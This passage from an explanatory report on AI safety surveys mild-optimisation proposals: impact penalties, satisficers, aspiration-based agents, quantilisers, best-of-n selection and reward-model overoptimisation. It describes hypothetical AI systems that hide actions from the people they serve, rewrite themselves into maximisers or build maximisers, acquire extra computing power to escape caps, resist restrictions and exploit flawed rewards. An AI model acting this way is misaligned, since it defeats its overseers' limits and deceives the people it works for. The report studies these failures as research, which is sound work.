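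Critics of all these designs argue that an AI cautious enough to be safe might never act. Cohen and Hutter mention an earlier finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their design partly addresses this problem by including a mentor who can act when the agent sees no acceptable option. But the agent is guaranteed only to match the mentor, and a superintelligence's most useful plans are often ones that nobody has tried. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* has the same weakness, because it would avoid an unfamiliar giant pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Programmers who find such caution a nuisance may turn it off in cases that seem safe, and a hard search could then exploit any error in how they define "safe".

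## Rules that tell an AI to stop at good enough

A pessimistic or uncertain AI avoids plans that might turn out badly. Designers could also tell an AI more directly to do the job reasonably well and then stop. This is called mild optimisation. LessWrong lists thirteen other names for it, including "soft optimization" and "optimehzation", but doesn't define it formally. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues say they want AIs that "try as hard as necessary but no harder", and they consider how to define that formally an open problem.

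Designers could put the instruction to stop at good enough in the meaning of the target, in the score the AI gives each plan, or in the rule it uses to choose among the scored plans.

### A clause in the target

The simplest version adds "and we also meant: do not overdo it" to whatever the AI is aiming at. Suppose the car-painting AI scores each plan by the probability that the owner will afterwards agree both that her car is pink and that the AI didn't overdo the job. An ordinary paint job leaves the car pink with probability 0.999, and she would then call it proportionate with probability 0.98, so it scores

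0.999 × 0.98 = 0.9790

If the AI also posts a guard at the garage, she will probably object, and the plan scores far lower. But a guard in plain clothes across the street, whom she never notices, brings the score up to

0.9999 × 0.98 = 0.9799

A strong optimiser therefore hires the second guard. Designers could instead base the score on what she would say if she knew everything the AI had done. That rules out the hidden guard, but the score then depends on a model of her informed opinion, and that model may contain errors.

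The clause is part of T, so it fails when the rest of T fails. If the AI has identified the wrong person as the owner, it will also use that person's idea of "too much".

Taylor and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with an AI that has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also admit tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The narrowest rule admits only the 10,000 originals, so the AI can't make any new ones. Designers want a concept between these two, but Taylor and colleagues were not sure that "conservative" versions of concepts form a natural kind.

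In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a more general reason to doubt that a clause telling an AI to stop at good enough will work. They study AIs with a fixed objective that judges outcomes rather than actions. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI produces a catastrophe unless its objective contains a prohibitively large amount of information about what the designers want. A clause of a few words contains very little by itself. It can convey much more if the AI already has a detailed idea of what people regard as overdoing things, as a language model does, and this is the best argument for including it. Even then, it may not convey enough, and Marklund and colleagues also apply their result to objectives learned from human feedback.

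### A penalty in the score

A penalty on effort would directly lower the AI's score for trying harder, but someone has to measure effort. Taylor and colleagues mention a few measures of something like a system's capacity to optimise, and they knew of no attempt to use one to limit a system. Time is easier to measure. Suppose the AI loses 0.0001 points for every minute it works. If it inspects the finished paint for an hour, it loses 0.006 points, more than the 0.0009 it could gain, so it skips the inspection. Phoning a security firm takes two minutes and loses it only 0.0002 points, so it hires the guard.

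Other proposals penalise what the AI changes. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested comparing two predictions of a few key features of the world, one for the AI's plan and one for doing nothing. The further apart the predictions are, the larger the penalty. Taylor and colleagues object that this penalty applies equally to effects people want and effects they don't. Suppose building a house changes the key features by 3 units, and a family living there would change them by another 5. An AI told to build the house can avoid the penalty for those 5 units by keeping the family out.

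Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting effects caused by achieving the goal, such as the family having somewhere to live. They admit that these aren't exactly the effects the family would accept. If the house later collapsed because of a bad design, the collapse would be exempt because it follows from building the house, but spending money on bricks would not be exempt, even though the family would accept the expense.

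Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe two later penalties that look at what the AI could still do after an action. Relative reachability, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises actions that make desirable states harder to reach. Cutting down a tree beside the garage would cost a lot because nobody can put it back. Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, extends this from states to goals. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, and the AI pays for any change in how well it could achieve them:

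penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

score(a) = R(a) − λ × penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

R is the reward for the main task, Qᵢ is the most the AI could achieve on auxiliary goal i after the action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The idea is that an action with large effects on many different goals probably has a large effect on what people really want too. Gains count as well as losses, so the AI also pays for acquiring power. The numbers for the pink car might look like this:

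| Most the AI could achieve on each goal | Do nothing | Paint the car | Paint it and fortify the garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting scrap metal | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Keeping the driveway clear | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Controlling who enters the street | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 1 | 24 |

The values for doing nothing add up to 40, so the penalty is 0.025 × λ for painting and 0.6 × λ for fortifying. With λ at 1, painting scores 0.974 and fortifying about 0.40. The AI prefers painting across a wide range of λ, from about 0.002 to 40.

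Overman and Bayati note that the method requires the AI to work out the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to set λ for a desired level of safety, and offers no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), measures like this need states that the designers can observe, so they suit only fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds.

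The designers must also decide what to compare the AI's actions with. If they use the world as it was at the start, they penalize the AI for changes it didn't cause, such as falling leaves, and give it a reason to prevent them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty then never applies to inaction and doesn't count the same effect twice.

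An AI that maximises its score will work as hard to reduce the penalty as to paint the car. According to LessWrong, it would try to push its impact as close to zero as possible, which may have strange results and would tend to break any impact measure with even a subtle flaw. A larger λ makes this worse. With λ at 10, the ordinary paint job loses 0.25 points to the penalty. Finding a way to paint the car that leaves all three numbers unchanged would then add nearly 280 times as much to the AI's score as the guard did, whatever that method does to things the numbers don't cover. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that uses every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing it while it does its daily tasks.

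Penalties can still be useful for systems that don't search this hard. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested one on language-model agents that could grant each other favours at the expense of an absent team. When favours that harmed the absent team were penalised, the share of "trap" favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so some of the safety came from doing less. An automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier edits seemed instead to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. However, the researchers knew in advance which harm to penalise. General impact measures exist because designers usually don't know this.

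### A threshold in the decision rule

Designers could keep the same score but have the AI accept any plan that does well enough. Bostrom has suggested this approach, called satisficing. The threshold must apply to the expected score. If designers only cap the score itself, for example at 1 for making at least one pink car, the AI will still prefer a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance.

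Suppose the AI may carry out any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. It can now paint the car and stop. But it can also choose a plan that scores 0.99999999 by putting the whole street under guard, because the rule allows any plan that meets the threshold. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which may well meet that requirement.

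How mild a satisficer is therefore depends on the order in which it considers plans. In the siren-world example, accepting the first candidate that passed inspection looked fairly safe only because the candidates came up at random. A capable planner may start with the plan most certain to work, which is likely to be extreme.

The threshold can also produce odd choices in the other direction. A reader of Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) noticed that an AI satisfied with an expected 9 paperclips would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 of them, because the average is 10. An AI that valued each outcome by its number of paperclips, capped at 9, would reject the gamble. But if it maximises this capped score, it will keep checking its 9 paperclips forever.

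### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

Armstrong's argument in that post is that a satisficer has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E(score if a maximiser acts) ≥ E(score if a satisficer acts)

unless other agents punish maximisers. If a plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the AI can rewrite itself and let the maximiser work out the details. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless designers manage to ban every variant of this trick.

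Some readers asked why a satisficer that could already reach its threshold would bother. One of them, BruceyB, supplied a case in which it has to. Sally is content with an expected 9 paperclips and goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally the satisficer would accept the 9, because it meets her threshold, so before the toss she expects

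½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is too little. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect 9. The only way for Sally to reach her threshold is to become a maximiser before the toss. She could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy in advance, but she would then choose the one a maximiser follows.

Other readers thought Armstrong had defined the satisficer badly, arguing that if it valued being content with 9, it would have no reason to change. Armstrong answered that this describes a maximiser with a capped score, and both sides agreed that the rest of the dispute was about words. Another reader suggested giving the AI hundreds of thresholds for the different things people care about, so that it could hardly meet them all while ruining something nobody had listed. Armstrong replied that this is formally the same as one threshold on whichever goal is furthest behind. He is right,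 but the extra thresholds would still rule out many bad plans.

A satisficer that can reach its threshold by painting the car has no particular reason to become a maximiser, so "want" is too strong a word for the general case. But it has no reason not to become one either, which makes its mildness unreliable. LessWrong calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It is consistent because a satisficer is willing to build another satisficer. To be stable, it would also have to make the AI reject replacements that don't satisfice, but a satisficer may be equally willing to build a maximiser.

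Instead of rewriting itself, the AI can build the maximiser as a separate system. Suppose painting the car pink takes forty steps, and writing a program that maximises the chance of a pink car takes three. Both plans pass the threshold. If the designers have also told the AI to prefer plans that take little effort, it will choose the program. LessWrong compares this to a sufficiently intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do her work. The second system may also keep maximising long after the first has reached its threshold.

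### Counting the effort of others

A definition of mildness therefore has to cover optimisation that the AI sets in motion. Under a proposal on LessWrong, building a second AI could count as a mild solution only if that AI also stays within θ, the permitted level of optimisation. The same limit would apply to any optimising process that arises as a side effect, whether in the AI's surroundings or inside the AI.

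Nobody knows what θ should measure. Energy and computing steps are poor candidates, because a short program can search very effectively and a long one can search badly. It is also unclear how much of the optimisation that an AI sets off should count. An AI that installs a thermostat has added a small optimiser to the world, because the thermostat keeps the room at one temperature. An AI that hires a painter has set a human mind to work, and the painter does the same when she phones her supplier. If all of this counts, almost no plan is mild. If only the extra effort counts, designers have to predict what the painter would otherwise have done with her day, which is the same problem with baselines that an impact penalty has.

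Within a single mind the problem is finer still. LessWrong observes that at many points in a calculation, taking the highest-ranking answer is just as easy as taking a random good one. A designer would have to rule out the maximising step everywhere, including in methods that the AI invents for itself. (LessWrong finds more promise in quantilisers, which choose at random from the better options in a trusted distribution, because a quantiliser isn't equally content to become a maximiser.)

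### Caps on time, computing power and scope

Designers can avoid defining mildness by limiting what the AI can do. A chess program at full strength is no fun to play against, and "challenge the player, but not too much" is hard to write down, so game developers restrict how many moves ahead the program looks.

Marklund and colleagues offer theoretical support for this approach. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, because doing great damage takes competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges the world. They prove that the right limit on capability avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable results. The recommendation platform described earlier fits this pattern. Its total value rose before it fell, so a cap that stopped the system near the peak would have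 been better than either extreme. Finding that limit is harder, because the designers would have to recognise the peak in V, and their best description of V is T.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how much an AI optimises while it is running would probably not be worthwhile, because the limit weakens all of the AI's planning, including the useful parts. The paper describes a short planning horizon as more promising, because it discourages the AI from optimising over long periods without making it worse at short tasks. This would suit a short task like painting a car better than a long one like running a power station.

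A cap also has to hold up against the AI's own optimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls for a principled limit on optimisation. It argues that restrictions block some of the highest-scoring plans, so strong optimisation favours plans that resist the restrictions. A limit set before the AI becomes capable is therefore safer than one imposed later on a strong optimiser. Taylor and colleagues say designers could simply tune a system until it was just able to achieve good-enough results, if they could first remove its incentive to acquire more resources. Otherwise, an AI limited by a small computer may rent a larger one.

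### Aiming for a range

Some of these problems arise because a threshold sets only a minimum. One of Armstrong's critics described an AI that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. This AI would not become a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot that range. A 2025 essay by Roland Pihlakas, which LessWrong lists under mild optimisation, argues that AI alignment needs models of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps things like temperature within limits.

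SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that work towards such ranges, called aspirations. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a version in which the user names several quantities and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. For example, the user might ask for ten apples or oranges in any mixture, for at most €1 each. Before acting, the agent estimates which totals it can still reach after each possible action. It then chooses an action, sees what happens, and adjusts its aspiration for the remaining steps.

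It often does so by mixing actions. Suppose one stall sells apples in bags of 6, another in bags of 12, and the agent has time for one bag. To get 10 on average, it goes to the second stall with probability p, where

6 × (1 − p) + 12 × p = 10

so p is 2/3. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's expected totals will fall within the acceptable set, provided that some policy can achieve this and that the agent's model of the world is correct.

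A correct average isn't enough for safety, since the agent could also toss a coin between no apples and 20. But many different policies usually satisfy an aspiration, and the agent can use this freedom to prefer actions that reduce the variation, resemble a default policy, or avoid putting it in a position to cause great disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against choosing whichever action does best on these criteria, because that would be another maximisation. Their agent chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × loss), so that actions with a lower loss are more likely. Suppose that 100 harmless actions have a loss of 1 and a faulty criterion gives one harmful action a loss of 0. An AI that minimises the loss takes the harmful action every time. With β at 1, the random choice selects it with probability

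1 / (1 + 100 × e⁻¹) ≈ 2.6%

This is probably the most complete answer so far to the objection that an AI will drive any penalty to an extreme. It also improves on plain satisficing. If the user asks for "at least" a certain total, the agent starts as a satisficer, but its range can later narrow to exclude the maximum.

The upper limit causes problems when more is better. If the owner's aspiration is a probability between 0.95 and 0.97 that her car ends up pink, and ordinary painting achieves 0.999, the agent has to leave the car grey about 3% of the time. She would do better to limit the paint, money and hours, but then she has to think of each quantity that needs a limit. The proofs also concern small, fully specified worlds in which no situation occurs twice. And the agent may still delegate to a maximiser it builds, as long as the expected totals stay within the set.

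So far, researchers have applied a looser kind of satisficing to language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method that chooses a model's answers by maximising one main objective while keeping other criteria above set thresholds. The paper leaves open whether this reduces over-optimisation. It may not, because the method still maximises the main objective, and an error in that objective would matter as much as before.

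### An imperfect limit alongside other safeguards

LessWrong argues that mild optimisation can help even without a perfect rule. A flawed impact measure may work well enough if the AI gets its impact fairly low and then stops, even if the measure would fail once an AI searched for the lowest possible value. LessWrong therefore recommends combining a small, clearly achievable goal with a penalty on impact and a mild decision rule. The goal removes the reason to paint a second car, the penalty discourages fortifying the garage, and the mild rule makes the AI less likely to find errors in the goal or the penalty.

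This is a good argument for including a limit that might fail, although according to LessWrong, designers shouldn't tolerate a known flaw elsewhere because they expect the limit to compensate. The argument is weaker if the safeguards can fail together. If a satisficer builds a maximiser, for example, both the target and the penalty are again under full optimisation pressure, and if the satisficer hasn't passed the penalty on to the new system, only the target remains.

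## Limiting an AI to choices close to a trusted sample

A satisficer accepts any plan above its threshold, however strange. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that also accounts for how unusual a plan is. Her quantiliser picks at random from the best fraction q of the options that a trusted source, called the base distribution, would produce. For the pink car, the base distribution could be what human painters do when they get the same request. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantiliser based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

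The quantiliser works as follows:

1. It ranks every action by expected score.
2. Starting from the top, it collects actions until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, it includes only part of that action's probability.
3. It chooses at random among the collected actions, in proportion to the probabilities it has included.

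Suppose painters use four methods, and the score is the probability that the owner says yes when she sees the car:

| Method | Share of painters | Score | Maximiser's choice | 10% quantiliser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink film that peels off after a week | 0.1% | 0.9999 | 100% | 1% |
| Three coats of paint | 4.9% | 0.995 | 0% | 49% |
| Two coats | 35% | 0.98 | 0% | 50% |
| One coat | 60% | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

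The film and the three-coat job together make up 5% of what painters do, so the quantiliser fills the rest of its 10% with two-coat jobs. It still sometimes uses the film, ten times as often as a human painter would.

A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum introduction to the idea, worried that a superintelligence could make a dangerous plan more likely to be picked by inventing thousands of trivial variations on it. This wouldn't work if the base distribution were fixed in advance, because a thousand versions of the film would have to split the 0.1% of painters who use film.

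### The guarantee and its proof

Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser. The collected actions have a total probability of q, so the quantiliser divides each one's share by q to make the shares add up to 1. For every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. The quantiliser's expected harm is

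Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a) / q) c(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm under the base distribution)

If q is 0.01, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance when a human acts has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance when the quantiliser acts. The proof holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, so designers don't have to define harm. They only need reason to believe that actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause it.

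A quantiliser achieves the highest expected score possible without giving any action more than 1/q times its base probability. This is because it gives the best action as much probability as that limit allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

LessWrong also describes quantilising as the best response to an adversary who can make some outcomes very bad, but can do only limited harm on average under the status quo. Suppose the adversary can add hidden harm averaging 0.001 across what painters do, and puts all of it on the film, which is then worth 1 less than its score. A maximiser would lose 1 every time, but the 10% quantiliser would lose 0.01 on average.

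The guarantee also limits how often the AI delegates its task to a maximiser, the possibility that makes satisficers unstable. If one painter in a million would respond to the request by writing a maximising program, a 1% quantiliser would do so at most one time in ten thousand.

### How small to make q

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined when this rule is better than either imitating people or simply maximising the score. He splits what the designers value into the score and a hidden remainder, which in this report's terms is V = T + I. If the hidden part is never positive, and its average under the base distribution is no worse than −k, then a quantiliser guarantees

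average V ≥ average T − k/q

With the painters' methods and k at 0.001, this gives:

| q | Average score | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.933 | 0.001 | 0.932 |
| 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.002 | 0.964 |
| 0.1 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.978 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The best of these settings is 0.1. Below that, the possible loss grows faster than the score. To find this setting, designers need to estimate k, the harm their trusted source already does without anyone noticing.

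The forum reader also suggested skipping the highest-scoring actions and sampling from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. Each action is still at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the worst-case guarantee is the same as for sampling from the top 10%, but the average score is lower. This makes sense only if designers have a specific reason to think that errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

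Carey shows that the case for quantilising depends on the assumption that hidden effects are mostly bad. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the score or imitating people. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Suppose one ordinary business plan in a hundred does unnoticed harm worth −1,000, and another one in a hundred does unnoticed good worth +1,000. The average hidden effect of people's plans is zero. But if the harmful plans have the highest scores, a 1% quantiliser chooses only those and loses 1,000 every time.

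In *When to use quantilization*, a forum post from the same year, Carey argued that the last case is the realistic one for a fully general, autonomous AI, because its actions can have very large and complicated consequences in both directions. He thought quantilisers might suit limited tasks where doing somewhat better than a human is enough.

The post also criticises a common alternative, adding a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score and maximising the total. Suppose the AI maximises score + λ × log(share of painters). It always applies two coats when λ is 0.01 and always uses the film when λ is 0.001. Such an AI usually settles on a single action, and nothing limits the loss if the score is wrong about that action.

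Carey tested quantilisers on three simple video games with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned, so an agent trained on the score leaned over and fell. In another, a pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned from the best-scoring human attempts and did better than the score-maximising agents in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one where the theory guaranteed their performance. These results are weak evidence about the quantilising rule, because Carey's quantilisers had only a sample of human play and could copy it only approximately. Real systems would have the same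 limitations, though.

### Many small choices

The guarantee covers one choice. If an AI applies the rule again at every step, and the harm depends on the whole sequence, the factors multiply. With q at 0.01 and a sequence that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, the bounds are:

After one step: 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001

After two steps: 100² × 0.000001 = 0.01

After three steps: 100³ × 0.000001 = 1

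A probability can never exceed 1, so after three steps the guarantee is empty.

An extreme example is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, then runs the record as a program after a million minutes. If the trader's choices form the code for a dangerous AI, each choice was only twice as likely as under the coin toss, but the whole sequence was 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

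The problem is less serious if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step. Expected harm then rises by a factor of at most 1/q, however long the AI runs. The harm can still add up. An AI that makes 10,000 decisions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, could cause an average of one disaster a day.

Designers can restore the guarantee by applying the rule once to complete plans, but the AI then performs much worse. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each worth a number between 0 and 1, and the base distribution chooses every number at random. A human-like plan drawn from this distribution is worth 50 on average. Choosing each step from the best 1% raises that to about 99.5 but loses the guarantee for the whole plan. Choosing once from the best 1% of whole plans, which keeps the guarantee, raises it only to about 57.7.

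### Results that the trusted source almost never produces

The same conflict arises in a single choice when the desired result is rare. Let s be the probability that the base distribution produces a success and h the probability that it produces a disaster. To succeed with probability p, a quantiliser needs 1/q to be at least p/s. The guarantee then allows a disaster with probability

h/q ≥ p × h/s

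The guarantee is therefore useful only if disasters are much rarer than successes under the base distribution. Suppose one in a billion of the plans a medical researcher might propose would cure a disease. For an even chance of a cure, q can be no more than two in a billion, which allows any other plan to become up to 500 million times as likely. If the base risk of disaster is one in a million, the bound on the AI's risk is 500, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. If the base risk is one in 10^15, the AI has at most a one-in-two-million chance of causing a disaster. Armstrong's search for an acceptable future likewise had a safe range because he assumed that traps were 10^20 times rarer than acceptable worlds.

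According to LessWrong, a quantiliser would tend to fall short of very good long-run outcomes if they are unlikely given the status quo. This is a serious limitation, because people would want a superintelligence mostly for results they can't achieve themselves.

Designers could make success less rare. For an AI that has to produce one paperclip, they could leave wire and simple tools within reach, so that many ordinary plans would work. This helps when people already know roughly how to do the job, but for a new cure, the designers would have to do much of the research first.

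One critic dismissed quantilisers by comparing them to a perfect optimiser that must describe its plan in fewer than log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 29 for q = two in a billion. The comparison is helpful, but it isn't an argument against every quantiliser. If the code gives short descriptions to plans that are common under the base distribution, a dangerous plan with a short description is one that the trusted source would have produced fairly often. The quantiliser's safety then depends on how trustworthy the source is.

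### Where a trusted distribution could come from

Human behaviour is the usual suggestion for the trusted sample, but the AI needs a model of it that also covers things people seldom do. A very good model might predict a particular person's next action almost with certainty. If it gave two coats of paint a probability of 99.99%, a 1% quantiliser would apply two coats at least 99% of the time, however the options scored. A poor model would leave more room for choice, but partly because of the model's errors. A possible answer is to model what the person might have done if different ideas had occurred to her, since people often fail to do something only because they didn't think of it.

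Two later proposals are meant to make the method depend less on fixed choices by the designers. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value III: Recursive Quantilization* (2018) attempts to use quantilising to define the target as well as pursue it. Such a design would need a trusted distribution over definitions. The multiplication problem would also return. If an AI chose a definition and then an action, with q at 0.01 each time, a harmful pair could become 10,000 times as likely.

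Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes tying the strength of optimisation to the quality of the score. Designers would derive the limit from theory instead of picking q by hand. As the score improved, the AI could optimise harder while over-optimisation stayed roughly constant. This is attractive because it gives designers a reason for their choice of q, which they might otherwise be tempted to lower whenever they wanted better results. But they would need to measure the score's errors, including those on the unusual plans that harder optimisation would reach.

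### Choosing the best of n answers

Developers of language models already use best-of-n selection, a method that closely resembles the quantiliser. They have people compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The language model writes n answers to a request, and the system returns the one that gets the highest score from the reward model.

An answer can win only if it is among the n that the model writes. The chance of that is at most n times the chance of writing it in a single attempt, so

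Q(a) ≤ n × γ(a)

This is the quantiliser's guarantee with q = 1/n. The two methods differ, because the best of 1,000 answers is in the model's top 0.1% only about 63% of the time. The system could get closer to a 1% quantiliser by writing 1,000 answers and choosing at random among the best ten.

The guarantee holds whether the score comes from a reward model, another language model acting as a judge or a written list of criteria, because the proof doesn't depend on how the score is calculated. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers makes no answer more than 1,000 times as likely. This is reassuring if the model writes something catastrophic once in a trillion attempts, because the chance rises to at most one in a billion. It is much less so if the model does so once in 10,000 attempts, because the limit is then one in ten.

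### Experiments with a stand-in for human judgement

Researchers would need a very large number of human judgements to find out how far selection can go before it makes answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised language models against these smaller models. They could then measure both the score being optimised (T) and the gold score it was meant to predict (V).

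They measured optimisation by KL divergence, which shows how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one:

KL = Σ Q(a) log(Q(a) / γ(a))

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection they calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 nats. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gold score followed simple curves:

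Best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning trains the model itself to write answers that score higher. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. With both methods, the gold score rises at first and then falls, while the score being optimised keeps rising. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

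Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n selection. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when KL is 6.25, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls back to its starting value when KL reaches 25, which would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose their formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their gold scores started falling later. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Using a larger language model to write the answers did not increase over-optimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. This is some evidence that greater capability does not always make the problem worse. But Gao and colleagues tried only two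 sizes, and did not think either model could deliberately manipulate the reward model.

They attribute most of the decline in the gold score to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may prefer them even when they are far too long. Under the usual assumptions, noise alone would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it.

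One of Gao and colleagues' examples also shows the limits of the gold model as a stand-in. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the reward model ranked "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. The experiment measures how far an imperfect model departs from a better one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between people's labels and what people actually want, which an intention target would have to close.

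Their most surprising result concerned the KL penalty, which developers often subtract from the score during reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its original behaviour. In their tests, the penalty allowed a higher predicted score at a given KL distance from the original model, but did not measurably change the gold score. Otherwise, it only made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would. They warned that this result might depend on details of their training set-up.

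Retraining the reward model on new comparisons looked more promising. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages, with fresh data at each stage, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gold score higher by β × d × log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each stage add up to d. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The researchers used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Adding a correction for length, a feature that models often exploit, did not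 stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Why a small KL divergence can hide a large risk

The quantiliser's limit applies to every action separately, but KL divergence is an average. An AI can therefore make one terrible action vastly more likely and still have a low KL. Suppose a dangerous plan has a base probability of one in a million. The AI carries it out 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the trusted source. The plan has become 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only

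0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

This matters most when the score occasionally contains enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more likely than under a normal distribution, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards even with a KL penalty, while being no more useful than the original model.

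For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t². Scores above 100 million then have a probability of one in 10^16. If an AI seeks out a plan that scores this high once in 10,000 decisions, its average score rises by at least 10,000, with a KL of about 0.003 nats. The other 9,999 decisions are no better or worse than before. If scores followed a normal distribution instead, the same KL could raise the average by at most about 0.07 standard deviations.

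Kwa and his co-authors also measured the reward models of the time and found their scores consistent with light-tailed error, which is less dangerous. But they noted that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error.

Another weakness is the trusted source itself, which for a language model is usually a system trained to predict text. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that KL limits become unreliable when the base policy is a prediction of what a trusted person would do. A sensible predictor never rules out behaviour just because it hasn't seen it.

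Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that, from some moment on, the person will do whatever raises the score. An AI that begins to act this way diverges from the predictor by about log(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats in total, however long it continues, because the predictor soon assigns the new behaviour a high probability. Over 1,000 steps, that is less than 0.014 nats per step. The real person might never have behaved like this. A quantiliser with a learned base distribution has the same problem, because its guarantee applies to the model's probabilities, not the person's.

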